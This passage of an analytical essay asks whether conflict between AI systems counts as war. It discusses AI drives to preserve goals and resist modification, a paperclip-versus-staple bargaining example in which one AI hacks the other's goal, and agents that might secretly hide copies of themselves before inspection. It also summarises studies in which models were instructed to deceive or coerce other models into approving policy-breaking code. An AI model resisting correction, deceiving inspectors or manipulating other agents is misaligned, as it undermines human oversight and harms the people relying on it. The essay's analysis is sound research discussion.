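Turchin and Denkenberger's definition doesn't settle whether the last case, gradual disempowerment, is war. It qualifies if war is whatever deprives people of their influence over the future, because its victims may lose as much as the victims of a hostile AI. But they also describe war as a method of achieving goals, and here nobody has the goal of defeating anyone. Individual campaigns within the process could still be warfare in the broad sense. Szafranski counts business competition as warfare, so a company that advertised against the computing limit for years might be waging it, even if it only wanted to sell more computing.

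## When the opponent is another AI

An AI that wanted the computing limit repealed might be opposed by another AI, perhaps one the government uses to enforce the limit. Much of what wears down a human army would not affect this opponent, because it has no hunger, no family at home and no comrades whose desertion might frighten it. It could still have a will to fight, but the losses that counted against fighting on would be those that made its goal harder to reach, such as the loss of computing power.

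How a rival could remove that readiness depends on how the machine works. Older theoretical writing describes an agent with a fixed, explicit goal, stored as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score. No one can identify such a formula inside today's language models. Training gives them dispositions, and what they pursue in a particular task also depends on their instructions and the rest of the text they are given.

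### Why an agent would protect its goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including a tendency to preserve their utility functions, unless their designers counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. An agent that foresaw this change would judge it by its current goal and ignore the satisfaction its later self would get from burning books. It would therefore give the outcome a very low score and refuse the change.

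*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will drop a plan or subgoal whenever it learns of a better one. Bostrom considers the motive more fundamental than survival in some ways. An agent that knows an exact copy will carry on its work has little reason to avoid deletion, but if someone changes its final goal, it keeps running and may work against its former one.

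The interesting exceptions involve other agents. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, even to its own detriment, and show this to a rival as a deterrent. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would make deals with it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) explores having an agent's owner give it an extra goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that goal instead of something the owner cares about. All these changes serve goals that the agent or its owner already has.

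Such an agent could still give up a fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI with a lower chance of winning has less motive to choose conflict over cooperation. Evidence that it will lose changes its plan but not its goal, whereas an attempt to rewrite the goal threatens what the agent has most reason to defend. Unless it has given itself that desire for revenge, it may even surrender more readily than a human garrison, because it feels no shame in doing so.

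### Two AIs and one deposit of metal

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. In a smaller version with invented numbers, each AI owns 50 tonnes of metal, and both claim a deposit of 100 tonnes. A war over the deposit would destroy 20 tonnes of it. The paperclip AI would win nine times in ten, but the staple AI thinks the odds are even.

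The staple AI therefore expects 40 tonnes from fighting (half of the remaining 80) and won't accept less. The paperclip AI expects 72. Their demands add up to 112 tonnes, so no division of the deposit satisfies both. The paperclip AI could avoid a war in three ways.

*It shows the staple AI that it would lose.* Once the staple AI knows the true odds, it expects only 8 tonnes from fighting. Both AIs would then do better with any settlement that gives the staple AI between 8 and 28 tonnes of the deposit than with war. The staple AI still wants staples, and if its rival's weapons failed, it would claim the deposit again.

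*It alters the staple AI's goal.* It breaks into the other system and replaces "staples" with "paperclips". The former staple AI then helps turn all 200 tonnes into paperclips. The staple AI would have done better by its original goal if it had surrendered the whole deposit, because it would have kept its own 50 tonnes.

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) suggests that two AIs could merge by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals, and handing everything over to it. *values handshakes* proposes weights that reflect each side's strength or chance of victory. This fails if one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. If the new AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.9 and staples 0.1, every tonne of material scores higher as paperclips, so it makes no staples. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would have the same result. Dai noticed this problem and concluded that the weaker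 AI would refuse to merge.

The two AIs could instead draw lots for the new AI's goal before building it. Fighting would leave the staple AI with 58 tonnes on average, or 29% of the total, and the paperclip AI with 122, or 61%. Both would therefore do better with a draw that gives staples a chance between 29% and 39%. If each extra tonne mattered less to the AIs than the one before, they might not need the draw, because maximising a weighted average of their goals could then mean making some of each.

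| What happens | Metal for staples, on average | What the staple AI wants afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 58 tonnes | Staples, if it survives |
| The staple AI learns that it would lose, and settles | 58 to 78 tonnes | Staples |
| The paperclip AI alters its goal | None | Paperclips |
| They draw lots and merge | 58 to 78 tonnes | A new AI with one of the two goals replaces it |

Altering the goal most resembles warfare. The staple AI loses everything and is offered nothing it could accept or refuse, so this outcome fits Turchin and Denkenberger's phrase about changing an opponent's will "without negotiations". Force also affects the other two outcomes. The staple AI settles for so little because it would probably lose a war, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* acknowledges that bargains of this kind are "necessarily weighted by power". But both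 sides agree to these outcomes and do at least as well as they would by fighting.

Nobody dies in any of these cases, so none of them is war under Žilinčík's definition, which requires physical harm to people. Under that definition, it also wouldn't be war if the two AIs wrecked each other's factories with unmanned machines and no person was nearby. Most people would call that a war, or at least something very like one, so altering a goal isn't necessarily peaceful just because nobody dies. Bostrom suggests that for software agents, keeping the same goal might be a key aspect of survival. If so, altering the staple AI's goal is closer to killing it than to persuading it.

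One objection is that a machine may have no survival worth protecting, so changing its goals would no more kill it than changing a thermostat's setting kills the thermostat. But if a country relied on the staple AI to guard its metal, the country would still lose the metal, and its government would hardly care whether the attacker had used explosives or edited a line of code.

### Why a peaceful merger may fail

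A merger requires each AI to know what the other has really agreed to. The staple AI could present false source code, or keep back some metal after losing the draw. Dai thinks it is much easier to check a new AI while both parties are building it than to prove what code an existing AI is running. Building it together helps them verify the new AI's goal, but doesn't show that the old AIs have given up everything they own. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that an agent could secretly change its surroundings before an inspection. The staple AI might, for example, have hidden a copy of itself.

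In theory, being able to read each other's code can help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can then cooperate safely, because a player who submits anything else will be betrayed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a less restrictive program, which cooperates if it can find a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Mutual betrayal also remains a stable outcome, so being able to read the code doesn't guarantee cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports that language models have both cooperated and deceived in such games.

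Leskelä doubts that this theory will apply to systems produced by training, because they may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain most of what it does. As a partial solution, Leskelä suggests an arbitrator, a much more powerful system that the parties build together to judge whether each intends to keep its promises. Building it would take a lot of resources, and the parties would do so only if the deals it made possible were worth more.

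Even perfect inspection can fail if it reveals too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could prove its army is strong by admitting the other side's inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country keeps them out, so the other side assumes that it is probably weak and offers too little, and they go to war. The paperclip AI could face the same difficulty in proving that it would win. The paper's remedy is a commitment to reveal the information only to a party that has made a matching commitment about how to act on it. This again requires each side to be able to verify the other's commitments.

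*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) avoids the question of an agent's goals by checking its actions. The agent must attach a proof to each action showing that the action complies with the contract, for instance by staying under a spending limit, and a separate program blocks any action without a proof. Neither party has to trust the agent. This works because the agent can act only through the checking program, but an AI that controls its own factories and weapons has other ways to act.

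An AI that can't verify whether its rival will keep a promise may prefer to rewrite the rival's goal, because it then knows what the goal is. People might also worry about AIs merging, because *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that an AI that lets people shut it down may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, and so may lose out to AIs that can combine.

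### What language models do to each other

Language models can hold firmly to an assigned goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, then sent messages urging them to invest in low-emission companies instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to the goal for 30 rounds. But when models took over from GPT-4o-mini partway through and were given a record showing that it had strayed, several strayed too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

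In another test, the researchers reversed the profit goal in a model's instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. An attacker who rewrote such a model's stated goal might hardly change its behaviour, which could not happen with an agent that simply maximised whatever its utility function contained.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether models can influence each other. In three of the five tasks, the researchers told one model to persuade, deceive or coerce another into approving something that broke a written policy, such as computer code with a security flaw. In a fourth task, the two models negotiated a meeting time for their users.

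| Instruction | Rise in approvals, in percentage points | Won its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade without lying | 19 | 36% | 35% |
| Deceive | 31 | 70% | 13% |
| Coerce | 6 | 54% | 45% |

Without any of these instructions, the first model got its preferred time in 3% of negotiations. The approval figures partly reflect persistence, because a model with one of the instructions could keep trying after a refusal, while the comparison conversations ended at the first decision. Models told to persuade honestly made false claims in 57% of the approval conversations, but excluding those conversations gave a similar effect of 18 points. The figure for coercion is low partly because some models refused to threaten. When a model rejected a request after a threat, it usually named the threat and said it had no bearing on the decision, but models found false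 statements much harder to disregard.

The fifth task paired two AIs researching the same problem. Persuasion added 21 percentage points to the share of runs in which one AI substantially redirected the other's work, and more than 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to persuade another copy of itself.

A rival can largely cancel an AI persuader's effect on average opinion. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations in which 18 to 42 agents, all running on the same model, discussed a policy on a small social network. With one persuader, 69% to 83% of the other agents moved noticeably towards its position in the sparser networks, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest. When a second persuader argued the opposite case, average opinion ended close to the opinion the model gave without any discussion.

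More capable models do not persuade better in every task. Smith and colleagues found no clear ranking in the approval tasks, and GPT-5.4 had little success at redirecting research, while the smaller Grok 4.1 Fast had a lot. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had models argue with 13 AI assistants about 38 topics. The arguing model's ability seemed to matter only when the assistant already held an opinion. Maritaca AI's *Persuasion by artificial intelligence* fits this pattern. Models pressed other models to write essays against the scientific consensus, and with one target the success rate rose from 10% for the weakest persuader to 40% for the strongest.

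### Why a changed answer is not a changed goal

These conversations did not alter the models. A language model's internal settings stay the same during a conversation, and the next one starts afresh unless someone saves the record. Many of the assistants that Nogueira and colleagues tested also agreed with whoever they were talking to. The median assistant did this on 50% of topics when the other model asked for its opinion and on 79% when the other model argued a case. If an assistant sides with a supporter of the death penalty in one conversation and an opponent in the next, its aims have not changed.

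A single answer can also depend on the question's wording. *Belief Cascades* therefore put the same question to every agent after each round and measured the probability of each possible answer. The agents' messages were a poor guide to their views, because the agents rarely mentioned a change of view even when their answers had shifted.

Where deception worked, the target may have kept its goal. A model that approves flawed code because of a false statement about how people will use the code may still be trying to apply the policy. In that case only its beliefs have changed, and correcting the statement should reverse the effect. To show that a goal had changed, researchers would need to find the new goal in fresh conversations, under different wording, and when pursuing it meant giving up something else the model valued. They could also try to restore the old goal, which an agent that had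 acquired a new one would resist if Omohundro is right.

But an attacker may not need a lasting change, since one approval is enough to put flawed code into use. The effect can also outlast the conversation if another model takes over the work and inherits the lapse, as some models did in the stock-market test.
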